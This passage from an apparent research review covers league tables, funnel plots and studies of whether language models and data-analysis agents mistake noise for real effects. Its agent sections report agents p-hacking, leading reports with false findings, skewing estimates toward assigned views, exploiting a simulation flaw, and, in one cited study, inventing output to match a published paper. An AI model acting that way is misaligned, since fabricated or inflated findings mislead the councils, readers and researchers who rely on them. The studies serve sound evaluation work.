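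Wainer describes this as more than a billion dollars spent on a theory that ignored the square-root rule. His evidence for that is weaker than his evidence on test scores. The $1.7 billion he cites covers all the foundation's education grants up to 2001. The foundation also had other reasons for wanting small schools. Its programme director told Rethinking Schools, in *The Gates Foundation and Small Schools*, that size was "an enabler", because adults and students in a small school would know each other. League tables full of small schools may have made the policy look better than it was, but Wainer doesn't show that the foundation adopted the policy because of them.

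### The funnel plot

Spiegelhalter presented the funnel plot as an alternative to the league table in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance* (2004). Each institution is a dot, with size on the horizontal axis and rate on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the average or target. Curved limits around the line, usually at 2 and 3 standard deviations, show how far the rate for an institution of each size could differ from it by chance. The limits are wide for small institutions and narrow for large ones, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

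For a success rate p and n cases, the standard deviation of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). The limits below use the fertility clinics' national rate of 14.5%.

| Cycles of treatment | Inner limits (2 SD) | Outer limits (3 SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5% to 21.5% | 3.9% to 25.1% |
| 400 | 11.0% to 18.0% | 9.2% to 19.8% |
| 1,600 | 12.7% to 16.3% | 11.9% to 17.1% |

Southmead's 21.5% on 82 cycles falls inside the inner limits, so its sixth place needs no explanation beyond chance. King's College Hospital is far below the outer limits. By this rough calculation, which ignores the extra error from adjusting for differences between patients, about a dozen of the 52 clinics lie outside the outer limits, and chance alone would rarely put even one there. The plot therefore shows the real differences that the study found without the meaningless ranks.

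Using wider limits partly addresses the problem of multiple comparisons. Among 300 towns, each with an expected 12 burglaries a year, about 17 will fall outside the inner limits by chance, and about one will fall outside the outer limits.

Very large institutions have a different problem, because their limits are so narrow that small flaws in the adjustment for differences between patients can push an ordinary hospital outside them. The University of Cambridge's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions* describes Spiegelhalter's solution of allowing for some variation in underlying risk, so that the funnel stops narrowing beyond a certain size. This makes false alarms less likely, but can also hide a modest real problem at a large hospital.

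Funnel plots became a standard method in England's National Health Service (NHS) for finding hospitals with unusual death rates. In 2013 they contributed to the decision to restart children's heart surgery at Leeds General Infirmary. BBC News published a funnel plot that year of death rates among vascular surgeons' patients, which shows that a news outlet can report uncertainty when a source supplies it in a usable form.

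### What rankings can still do

Goldstein criticised league tables for decades but did not want to abolish them. He thought they worked best as screening instruments, which can suggest where a problem may be but cannot diagnose it, and he argued that people are entitled to know how uncertain the tables are. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, also concluded that holding schools to account by test scores might be worthwhile, although rewards and sanctions for extreme scores mainly affect small schools. Foley and Goldstein (2012), in *Measuring success*, found little good evidence that league tables help or harm, and recommended that they carry prominent "health warnings".

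Using a league table for screening works only if someone checks the institutions it flags. If six of the ten lowest-ranked schools are fine, an inspector who visits all ten loses a few days, but a newspaper that names all ten as failing makes six false statements. In a commentary printed with Marshall and Spiegelhalter's paper, Colin Sanderson and Martin McKee suggested ordering published tables by something other than performance, such as geography, and showing each institution's rank for several recent years so that readers could see how much it varied.

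League tables are still in official use. In September 2025 the UK government began publishing quarterly rankings of NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services in England. The government's announcement, *Landmark NHS league tables launched to drive up standards*, mentions only in its background notes that differences between trusts close to each other in the table are "unlikely to be significant".

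The new tables also come with intervals that are easy to misread. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* guidance gives the example of a trust near the top whose rank could be as high as 3rd or as low as 90th. That range reflects how much the trust's scores differ between measures such as waiting times and finance, not chance variation in the number of patients who waited too long. A report that included the interval but called it a margin of error in the usual sense would be wrong. NHS Providers, which represents the trusts, says that when trusts perform almost equally on a measure, the scoring method can turn small variations into large differences in placement.

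### Why a language model might repeat these errors

These studies document mistakes by people, and none tested a language model. But language models might make similar mistakes, because developers first train them to predict the next word in enormous collections of text that include news articles. If most articles about a school that fell 20 places go on to explain the fall, an explanation is the most likely continuation when a user supplies similar figures. A model could learn to explain such changes even if every number in the articles were correct.

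This is a hypothesis, and some of its steps are uncertain. None of these studies measured what share of local reporting treats noise as a real difference. The training text also contains statistics textbooks and papers like Marshall and Spiegelhalter's. Developers then train models further, which could make them more cautious or more likely to offer explanations.

Models could also make these false claims because the data they receive is incomplete. Neither a model nor a reporter can calculate the standard error of a school's score without its interval or the number of pupils, although burglary counts alone are enough for a rough test. Supplying the intervals should remove most of the false claims if missing information is the main cause, but many should remain if the cause is a habit learned from news writing.

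## Experiments that show language models patternless or weak evidence

Several research teams have given models all the relevant evidence and had them answer from reading it, without running any analysis. Most of the tasks come from psychology or use invented data, and none concerns a town's crime figures or a school's results.

### Explaining random numbers

*The Idola Tribus of AI* gave each model series of five numbers, such as 2, 33, 9, 25 and 51, with the prompt "Please explain the regularity in the following number series in one sentence". A model succeeded on a random series if it called the series random or found a rule that fitted all five numbers. On the 100 fully random series, the average success rate was 26.8%, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, reached 52%. Some of the failed explanations by o3 and the smaller o4-mini referred to atomic numbers, tarot cards or telephone country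 codes.

Asking for "the regularity" implies that there is one, so the researchers repeated the experiment with an extra sentence telling the model that if it found no significant regularity, "you may respond that it is a random series". Average success on the random series rose to 78%.

| Model | Success on random series, original prompt | Success on random series, "random" allowed | Near-regular series called random, "random" allowed |
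|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 83% | 6% |
| o3 | 52% | 94% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 97% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Average | 26.8% | 78.0% | 19.6% |

The extra sentence did no harm on perfectly regular series, and every model still explained every arithmetic one. The results are more worrying for the series in the last column, such as 4, 8, 11, 16, 22, which would follow a simple rule if the 8 were a 7. The researchers count "random" as a correct answer here because no simple rule fits exactly, but the numbers clearly climb, and that answer leaves out the trend. Real trends in local statistics usually contain some noise too, so permission to answer "random" could make a model miss real changes.

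The percentages are approximate because o3 graded all the answers, and the researchers had checked its grading on only 21 descriptions. On the random series, o3 rejected 48 of its own 100 answers. The researchers conclude that o3 asserted patterns even when it recognised they were wrong, but o3 was given the rule behind each series when grading and not when answering. A safer conclusion is that a separate checking step can catch many of these errors.

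Four of the five models date from April 2025, and the fifth, Llama 3.3, is older. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer models, so the 26.8% figure applies to models that developers have since replaced.

### Choosing between 24 reports and 12

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, compared nine models with about 100 people on each of three tasks. In the investment task, each person or model reads 36 statements about two companies and must buy shares in one. The larger company has 16 good reports out of 24 and the smaller has 8 out of 12, so two-thirds are good for each. Another task does the same with two groups of animals, where the larger group has 18 good deeds out of 26 and the smaller has 9 out of 13. The researchers argue that choices should split evenly, and that a preference for the larger company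 or group shows an illusory pattern.

In the third task, the reader rates how strongly two events are connected, from 1 to 7, where 4 means "uncertain". In one story, the families of three construction company owners stay at the same bed and breakfast, and all three companies later raise their prices.

| Respondent | Chose the smaller group | Chose the smaller company | Average connection rating |
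|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.2 |
| Llama 8B | 17% | 48% | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 28% | 37% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.5 |

The models look much more prone to illusion than people, but an even split is a doubtful baseline for the first two tasks. Suppose an investor begins by treating every possible share of good reports, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After s good reports out of n, the investor's best estimate of the underlying share is (s + 1) / (n + 2), which gives

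larger company: 17/26 = 0.654

smaller company: 9/14 = 0.643.

This is shrinkage toward one half, and it is stronger for the company with fewer reports. The gap is tiny, but the investor has to buy one company or the other and would choose the larger one every time. A cautious investor would also prefer the larger company because its estimate is less uncertain (a standard deviation of 9 points, compared with 12). GPT-5's 9% could therefore come from sound reasoning. The comparison with people is also weak, because 100 answers from one model reflect a single tendency rather than the separate tendencies of 100 people.

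Mai and colleagues ran a control that partly answers this criticism. They gave four of the models a choice between a larger company with 14 good reports out of 22 and a smaller one with a slightly better record, 8 out of 12. The same investor would now prefer the smaller company, by 0.643 to 0.625. In the matching version of the animal task, the smaller group also scores higher, 0.667 to 0.654. The models still favoured the larger option in seven of the eight comparisons, so a uniform prior can't explain their choices.

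An investor with a firmer prior, equivalent to having already seen four good and four bad reports, would rate both companies at exactly 0.6. Anyone more strongly convinced that companies are average, which is a reasonable belief, would choose the larger one. GPT-5.2 may not have responded to the number of reports in the investment task, since it chose the smaller company 43% of the time in the main task, 43% when both companies had equally many reports, and 41% in this control.

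The models could use proportions. When both options had about the same number of reports but different shares of good ones, the models favoured the option with the larger share in seven of eight comparisons.

The connection ratings are better evidence of a fault. Some suspicion about the three construction companies is reasonable, so a score a little above 4 would not be an error. But GPT-5.2 averaged 6.2, between "very likely" and the top of the scale. Its average was 7.0 when Mai and colleagues added records that proved the connection, so its ratings barely distinguished a suggestive coincidence from proof. Its ratings did respond to evidence against a connection, dropping to 2.6 when the supposed effect came before the cause. A sentence such as "burglaries rose after the council dimmed the street lights" describes the same kind of coincidence.

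Asking the models to reason step by step reduced their average rating from about 24% above the human average to 11% above it.

### A treatment that makes no difference

For *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 1,000 medical scenarios, each listing between 20 and 100 patients who did or did not take a treatment and did or did not recover. In every scenario, the recovery rate was the same with the treatment as without it. The models then rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (ineffective) to 100 (totally effective), with 50 meaning "quite effective".

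| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 20.5% |

Carro and colleagues treat any rating above 0 as an illusion, which is too strict. If ten patients take a drug, ten don't, and four recover in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 43 percentage points. The drug might still work, and because the scale has no negative numbers, a reader who allows for that possibility will give a rating above 0. Carro and colleagues also note that models may avoid the ends of a rating scale.

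Neither point justifies an average rating of 76, because even with 100 patients split equally between two groups and a 40% recovery rate, the margin of error is 19 points either side of an observed effect of zero. Background knowledge doesn't explain the rating either, since the models tended to rate invented treatments slightly higher than real medicines, such as paracetamol for fever. The models may have miscounted the long lists of patients, and the researchers did not test whether counting first would have helped.

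A council report could have the same problem. If burglary fell by 20% both on streets with new cameras and on streets without them, the figures are not evidence that the cameras caused the fall.

### Does sample size matter to a model?

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised the best-known test of whether people understand small samples. They asked people to compare a large hospital, with about 45 births a day, and a small one, with about 15, and say which records more days when over 60% of the babies are boys. The small hospital does, because percentages vary more in small samples. It has a 15% chance of such a day, compared with about 7% for the large hospital, which works out to roughly 55 days a year against 25. For the same reason, small schools are overrepresented at both the top and bottom of league tables.

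*Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) reports that ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard both chose the large hospital, while GPT-4 answered correctly. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2025), Bini, Cong and colleagues asked four leading models of 2023 and 2024 three questions about sample size, 100 times each. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were right every time. GPT-4 was always right on two questions and always wrong on the third, and Llama 3 70B also got one question wrong every time. These are good results, but such questions appear in psychology papers and textbooks, so a model may have learned the answers from them.

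Another of their tests resembles local statistics more closely and is harder to memorise. The researchers showed models a chart of 40 past values and had them forecast the next ones. Each value's distance from the average was a fixed fraction of the previous value's distance, plus a random shock. A forecaster who overestimates that fraction treats a chance jump as a lasting change and expects too little regression to the mean. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash all made this mistake, as people do. The larger models in the study came much closer to the true fraction.

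A model that knows the principle may still give evidence the wrong weight. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about a fictitious gambling experiment, then offered them the same gambles. The models tended to copy the participants' attitude to losses, and did so about equally whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583. Yechiam and Tarabeih see this as a failure to apply statistical reasoning, but 43 people may be too many for a fair test. In one version of the experiment 40% of participants accepted a certain gamble, and in the other 80% did. With 43 participants, each figure has a standard error of only 6 to 7 points, so even the small experiment clearly separates the two attitudes, and a sample of five would have been a better test.

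*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) directly measures how much weight models give earlier evidence by checking how far new observations move an estimate based on either 8 or 64 earlier ones. The larger sample should get eight times as much weight. When the smaller models received both the earlier and the new evidence as counts, they gave the larger sample only 2.5 to 4 times as much. Sixteen new observations also moved the estimate about twice as far when the prompt gave their total as when it listed them one by one. Models with up to 397 billion parameters matched weight to evidence no better. A model could therefore react differently to the same burglaries depending on whether it receives a yearly total or a list of incidents.

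Some newer models may instead react too little to evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), sixteen pieces of evidence multiplied Qwen3's odds on the correct verdict about a scientific hypothesis by about 2.7 on average. They multiplied Claude Opus 5's odds by about 1.4, the lowest of the models compared. Such caution would make a model less likely to report false trends, but it could also make the model miss real ones.

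### Describing a line on a chart

Describing a series of numbers is closer to reporting than solving a puzzle is. Sen, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) built the BEDTime benchmark from nearly 47,000 pairs of time series and descriptions, and have since used it to test models as recent as GPT-5.4 mini. The models had to judge whether a description fitted a series, choose the right description from four, and write their own.

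One of its datasets contains share prices at 12 points in time, about as many as a decade of annual figures. GPT-5.4 mini correctly judged whether a description fitted the prices 68% of the time when given text and 79% when given a chart. Guessing would score 50%. On long artificial signals, it scored 89% with text and 97% with charts. When the researchers added random noise to the data, models given text soon did worse than guessing, while the accuracy of models given charts fell more slowly.

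Three people also scored 340 written descriptions of the artificial signals. They judged that 82% of GPT-4o's descriptions left out insignificant variation when it worked from charts, compared with 62% when it worked from numbers. It identified the main patterns in 89% of cases from charts and 36% from numbers. An automated reporting system that gives a model numbers as text may be using the weaker format.

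These scores measure whether a model can read a line, not whether it can recognise noise. Short-run movements in share prices are largely random, and the dataset treats a person's description of each movement as the correct answer. A model earns a point for agreeing that the price climbs at the end even if the climb was due to chance, so it could score 100% and still report every random rise as a trend.

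Reading errors also add false trends. In one caption from *CaTS-Bench* (2025), another benchmark for describing time series, a model wrote that an index "increased steadily", although the index had dipped in 2014 and declined after 2017.

### Which instructions help

Allowing "random" as an answer made a large difference, but general advice about good reasoning has worked poorly. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude treated statistical results on either side of the usual significance thresholds, 0.05 and 0.10, as if they were different in kind. Giving the models principles from the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values did not help and arguably made the problem worse. Newer and larger models were not necessarily better. Such a model might report a p-value of 0.04 as a rise in crime and one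 of 0.06 as no change, so giving it significance tests could replace one error with another.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that warning three models about bias slightly worsened their performance on judgement problems such as anchoring, though none of those problems involved mistaking noise for a pattern. Bini and colleagues got a small improvement by telling models to think of themselves as rational investors, but adding useful information to that instruction did not reduce the biases.

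One possible explanation is that the sentence about random series changed which answers were acceptable, while the other instructions only described how to think. If so, "write that the figures show no clear change if they don't" may work better for a local report than "be careful with small numbers". No study has compared these two instructions directly.

### From a test question to a written report

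Suppose a user gives a model the two burglary counts, 12 and 18, and asks why burglary rose. The user has assumed a real rise, much as the researchers who asked for "the regularity" had assumed a rule, and the model will probably give an explanation. If the user instead asks whether the risk has changed, the model can answer "not clearly". Many models could probably handle that question well, given how the better ones did on the hospital problem.

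Someone who commissions a report may ask neither question. They may supply a table of fifty districts and request 300 words, leaving the model to select which figures to mention and determine whether chance is relevant. A correct answer about hospitals shows that a model can apply the principle when the wording points to it, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will account for sample size when it writes the opening sentence of a report.

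The tests could also exaggerate the problem. Mai and colleagues discarded answers in which the model declined to choose a company, but a model writing a report can state only that burglaries rose from 12 to 18. Real data also contain real differences, as the fertility clinic data did, so some of the trends a model reports will be true. The share that are false depends on both how the model tends to respond and how often local rates really change.

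The evidence that models tend to supply patterns is strongest where the question assumes a pattern, as with the number series, or invites a causal judgement, as with the ineffective treatments. It is weakest for the choice between companies, where the supposed illusion may be sensible caution. None of these tasks let the model calculate a standard error, which a careful analyst would do first and a model that can run code could do.

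## Experiments that let analysis agents search data with no effect in it

An analysis agent is a language model that can write and run code, then use the results to decide what to try next. It can calculate a standard error, but it can also run hundreds of analyses in minutes and report only the most striking one, which is as misleading as picking one town out of 300 because its burglaries rose the most. Statisticians use the term p-hacking for searching until something passes a significance test. To see how often agents report noise as a finding, researchers have given them null data, which is data built or shuffled so that it contains no effect.

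### Forecasting returns

*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) reports the experiment on simulated investment returns described earlier, with 700 months of data and eight candidate predictors. Each of the four agents could build a forecasting model and then chose one of three verdicts: its model would beat the average of past returns, it would not, or there was nothing to find. In 110 of the 350 samples, called null samples here, no predictor had any connection to returns. Any claim to beat the average in a null sample was a false positive, and the false-positive rate is the share of null samples that produced such a claim.

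For comparison, Liu ran a conventional regression test on each predictor and on the average return of the previous 12 months. Because this made nine tests, he applied the Holm correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni. To count as significant, the smallest of the nine p-values must be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and so on.

The detection rates below come from 80 samples in which one predictor explained 1% of the variance in returns. The last two columns compare each agent with an equally permissive test.

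| Agent | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Gap to matched test, new samples | Gap to matched test, same samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | −10 points | +6 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | −10 points | −1 point |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | −3 points | +11 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | −42 points | −26 points |
| Regression test | 8% | 56% | | |

The agents broke no instruction, since Liu had not set a significance level. They were also more careful than an analyst who tests all eight predictors at the 5% level without correction. In 80 of the null samples, such an analyst would have found a significant predictor in 51% of them, while the agents claimed success in 16% to 42%.

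Any method can detect more by accepting weaker evidence, so Terra's much higher detection rate does not by itself show that it is better than the regression test. Liu therefore loosened the test until it gave as many false positives as each agent, and then compared detection rates. He set the threshold once with 8,000 newly simulated null samples and once with the null samples that the agents had analysed. The three commercial agents showed no clear advantage or disadvantage with either threshold, and Qwen3-32B did worse than the test. The design favoured the test, because the only real signals were simple linear ones that it examined directly.

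The agents were also overconfident. When Terra predicted that its model would win, it gave an average probability of 66%, but the model won 35% of the time. For Opus, the figures were 59% and 41%.

### One sentence about significance

Liu then added a sentence to the prompt, telling the three commercial agents to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, "taking into account every specification you evaluated". He also reran Sol and Terra without the sentence, in case OpenAI had changed the models, so some of their figures differ from those above.

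| Agent | False positives without the rule | False positives with it | Detection without the rule | Detection with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

A stricter standard always reduces the share of signals detected. Opus detected about as many as expected for its false-positive rate, since a regression test with a similar rate would detect about 39% of the signals. Sol and Terra missed more than their strictness would explain, since even a test with a false-positive rate of 1% would detect about 25%.

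The sentence did not tell the agents how to allow for their search, and the number of tests they count makes a large difference. With 700 months of data and a signal this strong, the z-score of the true predictor averages roughly

√(700 × 0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 2.7.

The predictor would pass a single test at the 5% level about 76% of the time. It would pass about 46% of the time with a Bonferroni correction for nine tests, and about 13% of the time with a correction for 300. An agent that counts every small variation as a separate test will therefore miss most signals of this size, which could explain Sol's 6%.

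A sentence about earlier research also changed the agents' verdicts. Liu gave them 160 further samples, some with a signal and some without, under three versions of the prompt. Opus claimed success in 32% of the samples when told that forecasting was very unlikely to work, 46% when told nothing either way, and 61% when told that earlier research had found a genuine signal. In the same order, the rates were 19%, 38% and 59% for Sol, and 34%, 68% and 87% for Terra. Some of Terra's models had exploited a flaw in this simulation, but its rate still changed by 42 points when Liu counted those runs against the effect.

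Some shift in the verdicts is reasonable, because an analyst who trusts the earlier research needs less new evidence. But the encouraging sentence also produced more false positives, and someone who reads only the verdict cannot tell how much of it came from the data. A council that asks an agent to report on "the recent rise in burglary" gives it similar encouragement to find a rise.

Two runs of the same agent with the same prompt and data disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. Liu suggests replacing the agent's final decision with a fixed test on data the agent has not seen. When he tried this with 360 later months of data, false positives stayed at or below 5%, but the test detected only 25% to 28% of the signals. For yearly local figures, this would mean waiting for at least another year of data.

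### Ten attempts at one comparison

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, studied a much narrower search. They took real outcomes, such as the finishing positions of Formula 1 drivers, and assigned an imaginary treatment at random, so its true effect was zero. Eleven models each analysed 240 of these experiments. In each experiment, the model had ten rounds to choose which background variables to adjust for, and saw the estimate and p-value after each round. It then told a product team whether the effect was significant.

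The models reported a significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, or 11.1% overall, which He et al. describe as double the expected 5%. But each model's first analysis, chosen before it saw any results, already gave false positives 7.5% of the time, so searching raised the rate by about half.

Ten independent tests would have produced at least one false positive in about 40% of experiments (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The rate stayed near 11% because all ten attempts compared the same people on the same outcome, so their results were very similar. An agent that searched ten unrelated measures would come much closer to 40%.

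As a remedy, He and colleagues propose fixing each analysis before its results arrive. They split each experiment into ten batches, and the model could use one batch's results to improve its analysis of the next, but not to revise the analysis it had just finished. The false positive rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%, about the same as with no search. When the researchers ran the analyses proposed under this rule on the complete data and picked the most significant, the rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%. A council could apply the same rule by choosing its measures and comparisons before the new year's figures come out.

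*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) applies a similar idea to data labelled by a language model. Here the p-hacker is a person who rewords the prompt until the labels give the desired result. To prevent this, the paper proposes that researchers publicly commit to a prompt and then run it on the next suitable model to be released. In two tasks with known answers, prompts that had produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next model about 73% of the time.

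### Asking for one compelling finding

The highest false-positive rates come from an experiment that let agents choose the question as well as the method. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study", and instructed them to discuss the alternatives they had considered and the exploratory nature of the finding.

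| Agent | Reports that led with a significant result | Of these, openings with no concrete reason for doubt | Of these, openings with a corrected p-value | Median number of tests stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 85% | 7% | 90 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88 of 100 | 70% | 25% | 312 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 31% | 7% | 342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 35% | 10% | 378 |

The request explains much of the first column. If the 18 outcome measures were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level in about 60% of trials, and the agents could also look within subgroups such as parents or older people. Leading with the strongest result is a fair way to choose the subject of a new study, provided the agent tells the reader how it found that result.

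Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their leading results for the number of tests, and Luna corrected 58%. But the agents usually put the correction further down the report, much as the ONS homicide article left its significance test out of the main points. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all reports that opened with a false finding and no concrete reason to doubt it, which is about 83% for Luna, 62% for Sol, 23% for Sonnet and 19% for Opus. These figures are approximate because Sol judged all the openings, including its own, and did not count the word "exploratory" as a reason for doubt.

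The agents' corrections were also unreliable, because an agent counts only the tests it ran, and it would have run others on slightly different data. In one application, Sol repeated the task on random subsets of the same data, and its count ranged from 6 to 194.

Gunsilius and colleagues therefore measure the effect of the search by repeating it. Suppose an agent reports an analysis with a p-value of u. They run that analysis on many random subsets of the data and separate the subsets where its p-value is u or lower from the rest. They then start the agent afresh on subsets of both kinds and count how often it chooses the same analysis. If it does so in a share a of the favourable subsets and a share b of the others, then

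corrected p = u × a / (u × a + (1 − u) × b).

The correction leaves the p-value unchanged if the agent chooses the analysis equally often whether or not it looks good, and raises it to 1 if the agent chooses the analysis only when it looks good. In the simulated trials, this reduced Luna's false positives from 98% to 5%, but it also missed more real effects. When the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in about half of the trials, compared with 79% for a test of employment chosen in advance. The method also needs hundreds of agent runs for each finding, which is a lot for a routine council report.

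### When agents hold back

Agents do not always search for significance, even when the prompt encourages it. Gunsilius and colleagues also used data from a well-known 1994 study of the minimum wage and jobs in fast-food restaurants, and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding". Luna chose its original analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsets and 7.2% of the others, so its p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.043. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose its own analysis about 90% of the time in both kinds of subset, and its p-value did not change. In 97% of its runs it declined to lead with the most compelling result. It sometimes recognised the study, but hiding the data's origin made almost no difference.

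The same model led with a false finding in 74 of the 100 simulated trials. One difference is that the restaurant prompt asked specifically whether the minimum wage affected employment, while the trial prompt let the agent pick any outcome. If that explains the contrast, asking "did burglary change in this district?" is safer than asking "what stands out in these figures?"

Evidence about assigned opinions is similarly mixed. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 either a pro-immigration or an anti-immigration view and asked whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The agents' estimates leaned toward their assigned view, although nobody told them to p-hack. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and support, the gap between the two groups' estimates was still about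 40% of its size in the real data. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the result on the real data with Sonnet 4.6, but not with Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Newer models may therefore resist an assigned opinion, although GPT-6-Luna found something significant in nearly every null trial when asked for a compelling finding.

Other work also suggests that default behaviour is fairly restrained. Miao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which ordinary prompts shifted the results only modestly, but explicit requests to p-hack shifted them a lot. Thomas and colleagues, however, cite a Stanford working paper by Asher and colleagues as evidence that agents p-hack often and without human direction. A paper by He and colleagues cites the same working paper for the weaker claim that agents' guardrails fail once someone rewords the prompt.

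Asking an agent to confirm a published result can do more damage. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), researchers told Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to look for defensible approaches that matched a published paper's results. The agents abandoned their correct judgement that an analysis could not be completed, and filled the gaps with invented output based on numbers in that paper. An agent checking a council's press release against incomplete data might do the same.

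Agents can also answer "no" to a direct question. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex answer a yes-or-no question about each of 11 real datasets on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). They repeated the questions after shuffling every column, which destroys all relationships. For five datasets, the average answer on the real data was below 50. For another five, it was clearly "yes" and well separated from the answers on shuffled data.

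The exception was a dataset on California schools, the closest of the 11 to a league table. The answers averaged 56, leaning toward "yes", but they overlapped too much with those on shuffled data to pass the researchers' check. When the agent found strong relationships in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the lowest p-value. Asking an agent to judge the stability of the conclusions helped little. On shuffled data, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the actual variation in answers between runs.

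### Choosing the right test

An agent that runs only one test can still choose the wrong one. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a benchmark built from 425 published or textbook analyses in economics, biology and medicine. The agent receives a question and a dataset, and must choose a test, run it and decide whether the result is significant. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the right decision on 93% of the 203 easier tasks and 58% of the 222 harder ones, which need specialised methods or contain damaged data. It made the right decision and also got a p-value close to the reference answer on 65% of the easier tasks and 31% of the harder ones.

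One task was to test whether tumours with more mutations also differed in purity. A few extreme values created an apparent relationship. GPT-5.4 identified these values but still used an ordinary linear regression, whose result depended mostly on them, and reported a discovery. A rank-based test shows no significant relationship. Local data often contain similar extreme values, such as one large city among dozens of small towns.

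The stricter score probably overstates the number of mistakes, because P-Bench accepts only p-values close to that of a single reference analysis. Its designers acknowledge that more than one test may be reasonable.

They also trained a small open model, Fisher-R1, on 8,642 simulated tasks with known answers, some of which contained no effect. The larger version reached the right decision on 66% of the harder tasks, more than GPT-5.4. When the researchers reviewed the smaller version's failures, they found many poorly chosen statistical models and badly handled data, but no failure caused by arithmetic alone. Statistical judgement therefore seems trainable, and simulated burglary counts could provide similar practice. P-Bench does not test whether an agent corrects for multiple comparisons, which matters most in a table with many areas.

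### Fifty districts and six measures

Suppose a council gives an agent six measures for each of 50 districts in two successive years. The agent then has 300 changes to search, as many as in the example of the 300 towns, and could almost always find one that looked compelling even if no underlying rate had changed. This case resembles the employment trials, which had many outcomes, much more than the ten near-identical analyses of a single experiment.

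Correcting for the search would make real changes harder to detect. By the z formula, a district with 12 burglaries would need 24 the next year to pass a single test, and about 40 to pass a Bonferroni correction for 300 tests. So the loss of detection that Liu found could be even worse in small districts. A better first step is to test whether the 50 changes in burglary, taken together, vary more than chance would predict. That takes one test instead of 50, although it doesn't identify the districts that changed.

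The share of an agent's claims that are false also depends on how often there is something to find. Take Opus's rates in Liu's experiment, 34% false positives and 74% detection. If half of all datasets contained a real signal of that size, about 31% of its positive verdicts would be false. If one in ten did, the share would be

0.34 × 0.9 / (0.34 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.1) ≈ 81%.

With the 5% rule, the two shares fall to about 6% and 38%. Local figures vary widely in how often they reflect real differences. Many of the fertility clinics truly differed, but few US counties show a significant change in poverty from one year to the next.

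These rates may not carry over to reports on local statistics. Gunsilius and colleagues set every effect in their 100 null trials to zero, and standard tests work well on such simulated data. The tests work less well on crime counts, because crime counts often vary more than the Poisson formula implies. On the other hand, Liu's agents had to choose a verdict, which a written report doesn't have to do. Among these results, the openings that Gunsilius and colleagues examined come closest to ordinary prose, but scoring whole reports needs a separate method.

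All these agents could also run code, and most of the commercial ones used high-effort reasoning settings. A newsroom tool that pastes a table into a prompt with an instruction to write 300 words may not give the model code execution or high-effort reasoning.

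## Audits of explanations and reports that models wrote from real data

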